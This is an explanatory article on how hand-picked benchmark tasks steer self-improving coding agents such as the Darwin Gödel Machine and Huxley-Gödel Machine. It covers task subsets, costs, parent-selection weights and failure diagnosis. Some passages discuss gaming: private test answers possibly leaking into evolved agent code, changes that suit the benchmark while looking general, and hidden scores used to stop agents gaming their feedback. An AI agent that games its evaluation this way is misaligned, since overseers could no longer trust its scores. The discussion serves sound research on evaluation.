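# How researchers' choice of test tasks shapes self-improving AI agents

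## What are fitness tasks, and who chooses them?

A self-improving AI agent is a program that rewrites its own code and builds on the rewrites that work well. To measure this automatically, researchers give each new version a set of tasks, called fitness tasks, and count how many it solves. The share it solves is its fitness score. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where fitness is an organism's success in leaving descendants. Similarly, a version with a higher score is usually more likely to become the starting point for the next one.

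The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, needs no test tasks because it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice for a working AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with experiment. Its system tries a change, runs the changed agent on programming tasks and checks the score. This makes the search practical, but the score is only as informative as the tasks, which people choose.

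### Agents, scaffolds and models

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To repair a program, it needs other code that shows it files, runs its commands, returns the output and determines when to stop. This code, together with the prompts and tools, is called the scaffold (many papers call it a harness). The model and scaffold together make an agent, and an agent built for software work is a coding agent.

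*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improvement methods by whether they update the model's parameters or rewrite the scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo. The systems discussed here change only the scaffold, so any gain comes from making better use of the same model. For that reason, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) declined to call their *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, one of the earliest such systems, full recursive self-improvement.

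The Darwin Gödel Machine provides an example of scaffold changes. Its seed agent, the human-written version that starts the run, had a tool for running shell commands and an editor that could only show or overwrite a whole file. Later versions could view selected lines and replace a single string. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

### The loop

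The Darwin Gödel Machine produces 80 new agents in a run, each through the same five steps:

1. Pick a parent. The program draws one agent from the archive, its stored collection of earlier versions, with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. Diagnose its failures. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
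3. Rewrite the code. The parent receives the proposal as if it were an ordinary software request and edits its own codebase, which yields a child.
4. Test the child on the fitness tasks.
5. Store the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

The diagnosis draws on an agent's failures on the fitness tasks, and its score on them sets its odds of becoming a parent. The scores also determine which agent counts as the best at the end of the run. An agent with a low score can still become a parent, because the archive keeps weak agents too. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench, meaning the chain of versions that led to it, each made from the one before, includes two drops in score.

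Other systems are stricter about which versions they build on. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, built at about the same time, always uses the best version so far as the next parent (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*). AIDE², a research agent from the company Weco AI, keeps a rewrite only if it gets a higher grade than the current best version.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides any search of this kind into three components: the space of agents it can reach, the algorithm that explores that space, and the function that evaluates each candidate. Fitness tasks are part of the evaluation function. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but it cannot change how the archive works or how parents are chosen, and its benchmark also comes from outside the system.

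### The benchmarks

Most fitness tasks come from benchmarks, which are published collections of tasks with a fixed way of marking answers. SWE-bench, for example, contains 2,294 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the project's code and the text of the issue, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked selection of 500 of these issues. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 software developers took part, and three of them reviewed each task for a clear description and suitable tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, still estimates an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

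SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, is a separate and harder benchmark in the same format. Its tasks are longer, and a typical solution changes several files.

Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Its developer uses it mainly to evaluate the coding assistant Aider. Most of the exercises require writing a new solution in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench repair may involve changing several files.

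Terminal-Bench gives the agent a job to do at the command line, such as compiling a program or configuring a server. A script then checks whether the job is done.

### Where people decide

Naming a benchmark settles less than it seems to. Before a fitness score exists, somebody has made most of the following choices.

- The broadest is the task family. For AIDE², Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, chose machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithms for combinatorial problems, and work on agent harnesses. They wanted a mixture that would favour general mechanisms over tricks suited to one task.
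- Next comes the benchmark or, in a small study, a single problem. Zelikman and colleagues used "learning parity with noise", in which a program must work out a hidden rule from strings of bits, some of them wrongly labelled. They picked it because it is difficult, quick to test and not well known; solutions to famous problems are easier to find online.
- Researchers may filter out tasks that nobody could solve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's builders took SWE-bench Verified in place of the full SWE-bench so as not to waste computing on them. Hu and colleagues filtered for size: from ARC, a collection of visual logic puzzles, they kept only those with grids of at most 5×5 squares.
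- Few groups run a whole benchmark during the search, so they need a subset. Robeyns and colleagues drew 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at random and used the same 50 for the entire run.
- The number of tasks is largely a matter of money. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350 with the model they used, against $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper one. A complete run on SWE-bench cost them about $22,000.
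- Thresholds decide which agents earn further testing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, an agent had to solve more than 40% of 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two before it went on to 140 more. The 40% was a rule of thumb, based on the noise in preliminary runs.
- Where several scores go into one, somebody sets the weights. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's formula gives 0.5 to benchmark score, 0.25 to low cost and 0.25 to speed, with cost measured against a ceiling of $10 per problem. Under that formula, saving $2 on each problem is worth as much as ten percentage points of accuracy.
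- Last is the set on which the researchers report the result. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, ran their best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection, after a search on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 49.0% of all 300 tasks but 40.1% after they removed the 93 that also belong to Verified. Their starting agent dropped by about as much, from 44.0% to 34.8%, so the shared tasks are probably just easier.

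In choosing coding tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's builders assume that a better score is a sign that the agent will also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds outside programming. An agent that learns to write better poems, for example, has not necessarily become better at changing its own code. In HyperAgents, their extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that proposes changes can therefore be rewritten too, but the fitness tasks and evaluation protocol remain fixed.

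Several groups can also help choose a single task. Users of a Python project wrote the issue, the SWE-bench team collected it, and paid or volunteer reviewers may have approved it before the experimenters put it in their subset. Benchmark builders usually intended to compare finished agents or models. Guiding a search is a different use, because the search adapts agents to whatever raises their scores on the tasks.

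### Search, validation and test sets

An ordinary machine-learning study divides its examples into three sets. Researchers use feedback from the search set, usually called the training set, to improve the candidates, and they use the validation set to choose among them. They keep the test set aside until the choice is final, then use it to estimate how good the chosen candidate is.

Researchers keep the examples used for selection separate from those used for the final test because a score used to choose a candidate is no longer a reliable measure of its performance. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. A candidate can also score well by fitting peculiarities of the tasks it was developed on. Testing on new examples removes both advantages. AIDE, the agent from which AIDE² descends, follows this practice when it builds machine-learning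 programs. According to *MLE-World* (2026), AIDE submits the program with the best validation score, which is then graded on a hidden test set. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), a study of automated agent design, three of the four benchmarks were split into 128 examples for the search and 200 for the test.

For a self-improving agent, a held-out task is one that played no part in proposing, selecting or tuning the agent. Papers differ in how they divide their tasks and what they call each set. In their ARC experiment, Hu and colleagues use a "validation set" of 20 puzzles to guide the entire search and a separate test set of 60 puzzles. HyperAgents uses a separate validation set for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, because an agent that imitates human judgements easily overfits its training examples. It has no validation set for coding or robotics,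 so it chooses parent agents by their training scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run uses the same pool of tasks to find failures to diagnose, to score agents when choosing parents, and to measure its headline result, a rise from 20% to 50%.

AIDE² holds back data within each task. The agent works towards a public score, while the outer loop ranks agents by a private score on data they never see. This makes it harder for an agent to game its own feedback. But the private scores still select the winner, so they serve as a validation set. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also ran their selected agents on four outside benchmarks. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count independent validation among the central constraints on the field.

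### What guided each system

The table covers the main experiments of seven systems. ADAS is short for the automated design of agentic systems that Hu and colleagues proposed.

| System | Paper | Tasks that guided the search | Further tasks used for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Zelikman and colleagues | 20 instances of learning parity with noise | 50 new instances; five other algorithmic problems |
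| ADAS, ARC experiment | Hu and colleagues | 20 small ARC puzzles | 60 other small ARC puzzles |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Robeyns and colleagues | 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, and two home-made benchmarks | None in the main run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified; in a separate run, a Polyglot subset | Full Polyglot; each run's best agent on the other benchmark |
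| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Wang and colleagues | The Darwin Gödel Machine's first 60 SWE-bench tasks, or all 500 of Verified; separately, Polyglot | SWE-bench Lite; SWE-bench-Live Lite, a more recent set |
| HyperAgents | Zhang and colleagues | A Polyglot subset; in other runs, paper review and reward design for a walking robot | Separate test tasks in each domain; grading of Olympiad mathematics |
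| AIDE² | Srikanth and colleagues | Private scores on three families of AI research tasks | Four outside benchmarks, one of them in weather forecasting |

In all seven, people supplied the tasks in the third column. One question is whether a different selection would have led the search to different parents, different rewrites and a different final agent. Another is whether the gains extend to work that had no influence on the search.

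## Which tasks guided the Darwin Gödel Machine?

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper names every task that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each SWE-bench task name includes its project, as in "django-11790", so readers can count the projects. The system scored its working agents on 60 tasks from only two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and a longer test for the best agents added tasks from a third.

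### Three rounds of tests

Zhang and colleagues judged it too expensive to run every agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested in rounds instead and gave more tasks to the agents that looked stronger.

| Round | Which agents took it | Tasks added | Projects | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | All new agents | 10 | 10 Django | 10 |
| General test | Agents that could still edit code | 50 | 25 Django, 25 Sphinx | 60 |
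| Longer test | Agents above 40% and in the archive's top two | 140 | 118 Django, 22 Astropy | 200 |

Django is a framework for building websites, Sphinx generates documentation, and Astropy is a library for astronomers.

The basic check catches agents that broke their own editing tools during a rewrite. In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 agents generated (51.3%) kept the ability to edit code.

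To reach the longer test, an agent had to solve more than 40% of the first 60 tasks, which meant at least 25. This threshold matters most early in a run, when the archive holds only weak agents and almost any working newcomer ranks in the top two. Once two archived agents score well above 40%, a newcomer has to beat one of them to qualify, so the threshold no longer makes much difference.

The longer test reduces noise, but it adds only one project. Its 140 tasks appear in alphabetical order, starting with Astropy and stopping partway through Django, at django-14855. Zhang and colleagues say these tasks are meant to give a more accurate measurement, but they do not explain how they chose them. Nine of the benchmark's 12 projects have no task in any of the three rounds.

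The mixture of tasks also changes between rounds. Sphinx makes up 42% of the 60 tasks but only 12.5% of the 200, while Django's share rises from 58% to 77%. An agent that solves half of the Django and Astropy tasks but only 30% of the Sphinx tasks would score about 42% on the 60 tasks and 47.5% on the 200, with no change in ability. Some agents in the archive were scored on 60 tasks and others on 200, so differences between their scores partly reflect which tasks each agent received.

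### Where the 50 tasks came from

For the general test, Zhang and colleagues based their choice of tasks on SWE-bench-verified-mini, a 50-task set that Marius Hobbhahn released on GitHub in 2025. They say it was designed to be a representative sample of the full benchmark.

*SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways to give coding agents several attempts at a task, is more specific, stating in its benchmark notes that the mini set has roughly the same distribution of performance, test pass rate and difficulty as the original. These measures don't cover the subject of the tasks, so a set can match the full benchmark on all three and still leave out 10 of its 12 projects.

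That may not matter much when the small set is used only to estimate a finished agent's score with little compute, as long as it is about as hard as the large one. It matters more in a search, because the failures to diagnose also come from those tasks. For instance, tasks about websites and documentation are unlikely to reveal a weakness that appears only in numerical or plotting code.

The mini set also takes up less disk space, which *SWE-Replay* gives as 5 gigabytes, compared with 130 for the original. It has a tenth of the tasks but needs only about a twenty-sixth of the storage. Drawing all 50 tasks from two projects would help to explain this, because tasks from one project can share much of their software environment. Storage may well have been one reason for the selection, although *SWE-Replay* mentions it only as a feature of the result.

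Other descriptions of the set conflict with this one. The page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* on Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents calls it a random subset, as does the accompanying paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). A simple random draw is very unlikely to have produced this set. SWE-bench Verified has at least 22 Astropy tasks, and a random 50 of its 500 tasks would include none of them only about 9% of the time. The draw would also have had to leave out every task from nine other projects.

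The published lists show two further details:

- The match with the mini set is close but not exact. Of the 50 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' list, 48 also appear in the list that *SWE-Replay* prints. The other two are different Sphinx tasks, so the split between projects is the same.
- The Django tasks come mostly from one period. GitHub numbers the contributions to a project in sequence, and 24 of the 25 Django tasks have numbers between 11790 and 12774. Across all three rounds, the Django numbers run from 9296 to 16661.

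Many of the test tasks come from Django partly because many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified do. The three rounds together contain 153 Django tasks, so Django makes up at least 31% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the benchmark as one of the best public tests of coding agents but limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

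Zhang and colleagues also assume that people have already removed the unsolvable tasks. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own infrastructure. If Epoch AI's estimated error rate of 5–10% also holds for the 200 tasks used here, 10 to 20 of them are faulty.

### The Polyglot tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search on Polyglot, partly because they think SWE-bench tasks are probably in the language models' training data. SWE-bench is one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, while they consider Polyglot more niche and less likely to have been included. Prior exposure could skew the search, for example by favouring a scaffold that helps the model recall a known fix. It would not by itself explain a rise in score, because the seed agent and its descendants use the same model.

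Polyglot also let Zhang and colleagues test their agents in several programming languages and compare them with Aider, which human developers had tuned against the benchmark for over a year. On the public Polyglot leaderboard, an agent can see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt and didn't show the agent the results, which they consider closer to ordinary programming work, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

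Here the researchers did draw the tasks at random. The 50-task list contains 11 exercises in Java, 10 in Python, 9 in Rust, 8 each in Go and JavaScript, and 4 in C++. Even the ten-task list includes all six languages. The 50 tasks use only 38 different exercise names, and one exercise, "wordy", appears in four languages. One Python exercise, "dominoes", is in both lists.

The rule for further testing was simpler than on SWE-bench. An agent that solved more than 40% of the first ten tasks went on to the 50-task set, whatever its rank in the archive. With only ten tasks, luck plays a large part. An agent that solves half of such exercises on average would get fewer than the required five about 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues later ran the seed agent and the best agent on the full benchmark to estimate the gain more accurately.

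### The SWE-bench result

The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline result is a rise from 20.0% to 50.0%. Under the promotion rule, the best agent's 50.0% comes from the 200-task set, so it solved 100 tasks.

The seed agent's 20.0% could be 12 of 60 tasks or 40 of 200, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which. Forty of 200 seems more likely, because they evidently gave the 200-task test to at least one agent that had not qualified for it under the rule. They report 23.0% for a version of the system without an archive, which is 46 of 200 tasks but not a whole number out of 60. If the seed agent took only the 60-task test, part of the difference between 20.0% and 50.0% could come from the change in tasks.

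Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with OpenHands, a coding agent built by people. On 16 April 2025, OpenHands had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified among open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. It also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands solved 102 of the same 200 tasks (51.0%), two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, and 53.0% of all 500.

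The two OpenHands scores also give a rough check on the subset's difficulty. They correspond to 102 of the 200 tasks in the subset (51.0%) and 265 of all 500, so OpenHands solved 163 of the other 300 (54.3%). The difference is small enough to be chance. For this agent at least, the 200 tasks were not unusually easy, despite coming from so few projects.

The check covers only difficulty, so it does not show whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewrites would help as much on the other nine projects. The comparison also slightly favours the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its search used these 200 tasks to pick its best agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents still scored higher.

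Zhang and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, but the results date from 2025. In the SWE-bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) both solved the tasks and rewrote the agents. Later models do much better on nearly the same tasks. On Princeton's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) solved 72% of the mini set with SWE-Agent, a human-written scaffold.

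Zhang and colleagues have also released the code, the seed agent's logs and scores on both benchmarks, and the models' output from the experiments.

### What the tests cost

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost $22,000. The two comparison runs, one without self-improvement and one without the archive, cost about $10,000 each.

Running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or nearly $6 per task. At that rate, the 60-task tests of the 41 working agents would come to about $14,000. The remainder had to cover the basic checks of the broken agents, the longer tests and the rewriting itself. Each longer test added about $800. Testing the same 41 agents on all 500 tasks would have cost about $120,000. These figures are rough because the better agents tended to cost more to run than the seed agent.

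A Polyglot task cost about 8 cents, so testing an agent on the full 225-task benchmark cost about $19. Zhang and colleagues could also afford to run the whole Polyglot search three times to see how much the outcome varied. They suggest the difference in price reflects the tasks' complexity. But they also used different models, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the Polyglot tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the tasks and how much from the models.

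### Later studies that use the same tasks

Other researchers besides Wang and colleagues have since used the same small sets. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) adopts the Darwin Gödel Machine's set of 50 tasks, 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx. Reusing the tasks makes results easier to compare, but it also leaves the same ten projects out of several studies.

*COMPAS* (2026), a study of automated search for better code generation, uses the 50 tasks of the mini set as its final test, partly because of their practical cost. For the search, the researchers drew another 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and removed those that overlapped with the test, which left 44. *COMPAS* therefore holds out tasks that helped guide the Darwin Gödel Machine's search.

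Even on a small budget, researchers can choose a more varied set of tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* also uses 60 tasks for its main comparison, but takes them from 11 projects in SWE-bench Pro.

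## How does the task set steer the search?

In a Darwin Gödel Machine run, the fitness tasks help determine whether a new agent enters the archive, how often the program picks it as a parent, and which weakness the next rewrite is meant to fix. These effects build up over the run because each agent inherits its parent's code.

### Entering the archive

In the SWE-bench run, almost half of the new agents failed the basic check on ten Django tasks and so did not enter the archive. In the runs without self-improvement or without an archive, about two-thirds failed it. The choice of Django probably makes little difference here, since an agent that can no longer save a file will fail on any project.

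The choice of tasks matters more when the check depends on a score. HyperAgents, the system's successor, also starts with a small subset of tasks. According to the *experiment logs* page of its documentation, an agent gets the full evaluation only if it scores above zero. If the subset has ten tasks, an agent that solves an average of 20% of such tasks would solve none about 11% of the time. A working agent could therefore miss the full evaluation through bad luck, or because those ten tasks require something it cannot do.

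### Choosing a parent

For each agent in the archive, the program calculates a weight from its score and its number of working children, meaning children that can still edit code:

- weight = s × h
- s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5)))
- h = 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible because they have no failures to diagnose. This rule made no difference on SWE-bench, where the best agent reached 50%. The program draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and it can draw the same agent more than once.

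The first factor, s, converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues centered the curve on a score of 50% and set its steepness to 10. The second factor, h, gives more weight to agents with fewer working children. One working child halves an agent's weight, and three reduce it to a quarter.

| Score | Weight with no working children | With one | With three |
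|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 0.731 | 0.366 | 0.183 |

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to be the next parent as an agent that solves 20% and has the same number of working children. For an agent at 20%, solving one more task out of 60 raises its selection weight by about 17%. An agent's weight falls as it produces working children, so an agent at 50% with ten working children has a slightly lower weight than an agent at 20% with none.

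The mixture of tasks affects this calculation. In an invented example, agent A solves 60% of Django tasks, 20% of Sphinx tasks and 30% of Astropy tasks, while agent B solves 45%, 50% and 30%. Neither agent has any children. The program could score them on the 60 tasks of the first two rounds (35 Django, 25 Sphinx) or on all 200 (153 Django, 25 Sphinx, 22 Astropy).

| Tasks used | A's score | B's score | A's weight divided by B's |
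|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 43.3% | 47.1% | 0.79 |
| 200 | 51.7% | 44.0% | 1.53 |

B is the more likely parent on the 60 tasks, but A is more likely on the 200 tasks, because Django makes up a larger share of them and A is better at Django. If these were the only two agents in the archive, switching from the 60 tasks to the 200 would raise A's chance of being picked from 44% to 61%, with no change in either agent.

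The agents' ranking can also depend on which of them takes the longer test. If only A takes it, A's score rises to 51.7% while B's stays at 47.1%, and A's weight is 1.27 times B's. If only B takes it, B's score falls to 44.0%, which almost eliminates its lead and makes it less likely to become a parent, even though B qualified for the longer test by doing well.

Such comparisons do occur, because the archive holds scores from both sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues use one score per agent in their rule for choosing parents, and they describe no correction for which tasks the agent was tested on. A summary on the paper's Hugging Face page, *Darwin Godel Machine*, gives scores of 40.5% for one influential agent and 23.3% for its parent. If these figures are right, the agent solved 81 of 200 tasks and its parent solved 14 of 60, since neither 40.5% of 60 nor 23.3% of 200 is close to a whole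 number.

When HyperAgents chooses parents, it scales the scores of agents that took only the small first stage to make them comparable with scores from full evaluations, according to the *evolution loop* page of its documentation. Scaling can adjust for a smaller number of tasks but not for a different mixture of them. To correct for the mixture, the program would have to compare agents on the tasks they share or weight the projects equally.

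It is unclear how much the mixture mattered in the real run, because Zhang and colleagues report scores for the whole set and not for each project. If their agents ranked about the same on Django as on Sphinx, the change in mixture would have had little effect on the overall order.

### Diagnosing failures

Scores influence which agent the system modifies next. The content of the modification comes from a failed task.

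In the SWE-bench run, OpenAI's o1 model diagnoses the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the text of the issue and the parent's patch (its code changes). It also reads SWE-bench's private tests and their results, which the agent never sees while it works on a task. The model then summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements and writes one up as a GitHub issue, which is all that the parent receives.

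The task set therefore limits which weaknesses the model can find, and the share of tasks from each project affects which ones it is likely to find. On the 60 tasks, agent A from the example above fails 14 Django tasks and 20 Sphinx tasks, so a failure picked at random would come from Sphinx 59% of the time. On the 200 tasks, it fails about 61 Django, 20 Sphinx and 15 Astropy tasks, and Sphinx's share drops to 21%. With the longer test, most diagnoses would be of Django failures, even though Django is the project where A is already strongest.

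Faulty tasks also account for a growing share of the diagnoses as agents improve. Suppose that 10 to 20 of the 200 tasks are faulty, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and that no agent can pass them. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks fails 160, of which 6–13% are faulty. An agent that solves 50% fails 100, of which 10–20% are faulty. When the model diagnoses a failure on a faulty task, it looks for a weakness in the agent even though the fault is in the task.

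Giving the private tests to the diagnosing model also creates a risk that the answers could end up in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the model that improvements must not be specific to any issue or repository, that new tools should work on any GitHub project, and that it should avoid hard-coded details such as file paths. They also inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised or overfitted to particular tests. They note that the improvements often help with other tasks and models.

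These reasonable precautions make it unlikely that the agents simply stored answers. They are less useful against changes that look general but suit the benchmark. If several private tests require an exact error message, for example, the model might propose that the agent always copy the wording of error messages from the issue. The proposal would name no project and contain no answer, yet its value would depend on how these tests were written. A person reading the code could easily miss this.

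Researchers also describe the task family to the model directly. On Polyglot, the diagnosis prompt lists the six programming languages the agent must handle. On SWE-bench, the seed agent's instructions already refer to "a Python code repository". The agent is therefore partly adapted to the benchmark before the first rewrite.

### Comparing several failures

A single failure is weak evidence, because it may come from an oddity of one task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, criticise earlier systems for generally basing each rewrite on one failed attempt. Their system can do the same, but it has two other options:

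- It can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks and look for a recurring weakness.
- It can compare two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one of them succeeded, the system asks the other to adopt whatever made the difference.

Neither option needs extra test runs, because the archive already holds the logs.

Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a mathematical model. In the model, an agent has many small features, each either right or wrong, and it solves a task only if every feature the task needs is right. After one failure, any of the features needed for that task could be at fault. If two failures have the same cause, it must be among the features that both tasks need. That is usually a shorter list, so the next rewrite is more likely to change the faulty feature. In simulations of this model, the system reached better agents sooner than the Darwin Gödel Machine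 whenever comparisons made a successful fix more likely.

The model assumes that the two failures share a cause, and it takes the task pool as given. If most tasks come from Django, a weakness that appears in two of them may be specific to Django. Comparing tasks from different projects would better test whether the weakness is general.

On Polyglot, the system raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. This result doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed, because the system also uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's parent selection method.

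When the Mendel Gödel Machine picks a new task for an agent, it gives extra weight to tasks that at least one earlier agent has failed. This produces more failures to learn from and more tasks that several agents have attempted. It also lets some tasks influence the search more than others, and can make an agent's score lower than it would be on a random sample of tasks.

### Traces of the tasks in the evolved code

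Zhang and colleagues printed the code changes that led to their best SWE-bench agent. The clearest sign of the benchmark in them is a patch checker. After each attempt at a task, the checker rejects the patch if it is empty or changes only test files. The agent then starts again from the original code, with a note that its solution must change the main source files. It gets up to three attempts.

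To recognise a test file, the checker looks for any of three features in its path:

- it starts with "tests/"
- it starts with "test_"
- it ends with "_test.py"

The last of these works only for Python. Go test files, for example, end in "_test.go", so the checker would classify most of them as source code.

The rule doesn't even cover all Python projects. Django and Sphinx keep their tests in a top-level folder called "tests", which the checker recognises. Astropy keeps its tests inside the package, in paths that start with "astropy/", so the checker would accept a patch that changes only tests. The rule therefore works for the two projects on which every working agent was scored, but not for Astropy, which appears only in the longer test.

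This match may be a coincidence. The agent's own codebase also has a top-level "tests" folder, and the examples the agent wrote to test its checker use files from that folder. The agent may have copied the pattern from its own code rather than from the benchmark.

The checker's purpose is more closely tied to SWE-bench than its file names are. On SWE-bench, a patch that changes only tests is almost certain to fail, because the benchmark uses its own tests to check whether the program works. Trying again therefore doesn't lower the agent's score. In ordinary software work, however, a developer might ask an agent to add missing tests. The checker would reject a correct answer, and the agent would then be told to change the source code as well.

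The tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single string are more general, with no reference to Python, Django or bug reports. The seed agent's instructions already explained how to view a range of lines with a shell command, and the change made this part of the editing tool.

The tasks can still affect whether such a tool survives and spreads. Viewing only part of a file saves a lot of text when the file has thousands of lines, as some in Django do, but much less in a short, single-file exercise. A general tool may therefore raise the score on one benchmark and do little on another, which would change how often the agent that has it becomes a parent.

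Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement from a company where some of the researchers work, lists the same mixture of improvements. They include the patch check and the better file tools, along with ranking several solutions and keeping a history of failed attempts. The last two could help in almost any field where an agent can try more than once.

### Do high scores identify good parents?

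The parent rule assumes that a high-scoring agent is a good starting point for further changes. A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always modifies the highest-scoring agent did worse than the normal version, which follows the score less closely. The variant reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the normal version, and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 38.0%.

The Polyglot difference is only four tasks out of 50. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the normal version three times, it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so 30.0% would be unusually low for it. On SWE-bench, they ran each version once.

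Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tested the assumption more directly. After each run, they found the highest score that any descendant reached for every agent that had descendants. They then measured how well this score correlated with the number the system had used to judge the agent. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. In the weighted figures, agents that had taken more tests count for more.

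| System and what it uses to judge an agent | 60 SWE-bench tasks, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent: own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: results of the whole family | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score was therefore a useful but weak guide to how well its descendants would do. Noise in the scores could have weakened the correlations, even if the agents' true abilities predicted their descendants' success well. A score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, while the best final agent was only 17 points above the seed agent. But the correlations could also have been strengthened because agents with high scores become parents more often, which gives them more chances to produce an outstanding descendant.

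The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the total number of tasks the clade's members have solved by the total they have attempted. Suppose agent X solves 8 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 12 and 13 of 20. Its clade has solved 33 of 60, or 55%. Agent Y solves 10 of 20, but its children solve 8 and 9 of 20, so its clade has solved 45%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour X, even though Y itself solved more tasks.

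The system draws a random number for each agent from a range around its clade's result and modifies the agent with the highest draw, so it does not always choose from the clade with the highest result. The range is wide for clades with few tests, which gives their agents some chance of being chosen, and it narrows towards the end of the run. After each test, the system also decides whether to continue testing or create a new agent, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first few tasks.

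Wang and colleagues define an agent's true value as the expected performance of the final agent chosen from its clade. They prove that a search with access to this value could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. A real system can only estimate an agent's true value from past tests.

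To compare the estimate fairly with the older rules, the researchers excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, since these would have included part of what the estimate was supposed to predict. The estimate's advantage is clear on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, it is large in the weighted figures but small in the unweighted ones (0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44). Each system's correlation also comes from a separate run with different agents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 of 800 tests, when it repeatedly exceeded the amount of text its model could take in.

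Final scores differed modestly. Starting from 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent reached 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Self-Improving Coding Agent's 30. On Polyglot, the percentages correspond to 18, 16 and 15 of 59 tasks (one of the 60 exercises in the Darwin Gödel Machine's lists is a duplicate), up from 12. Computing time differed much more. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Part of that saving comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel.

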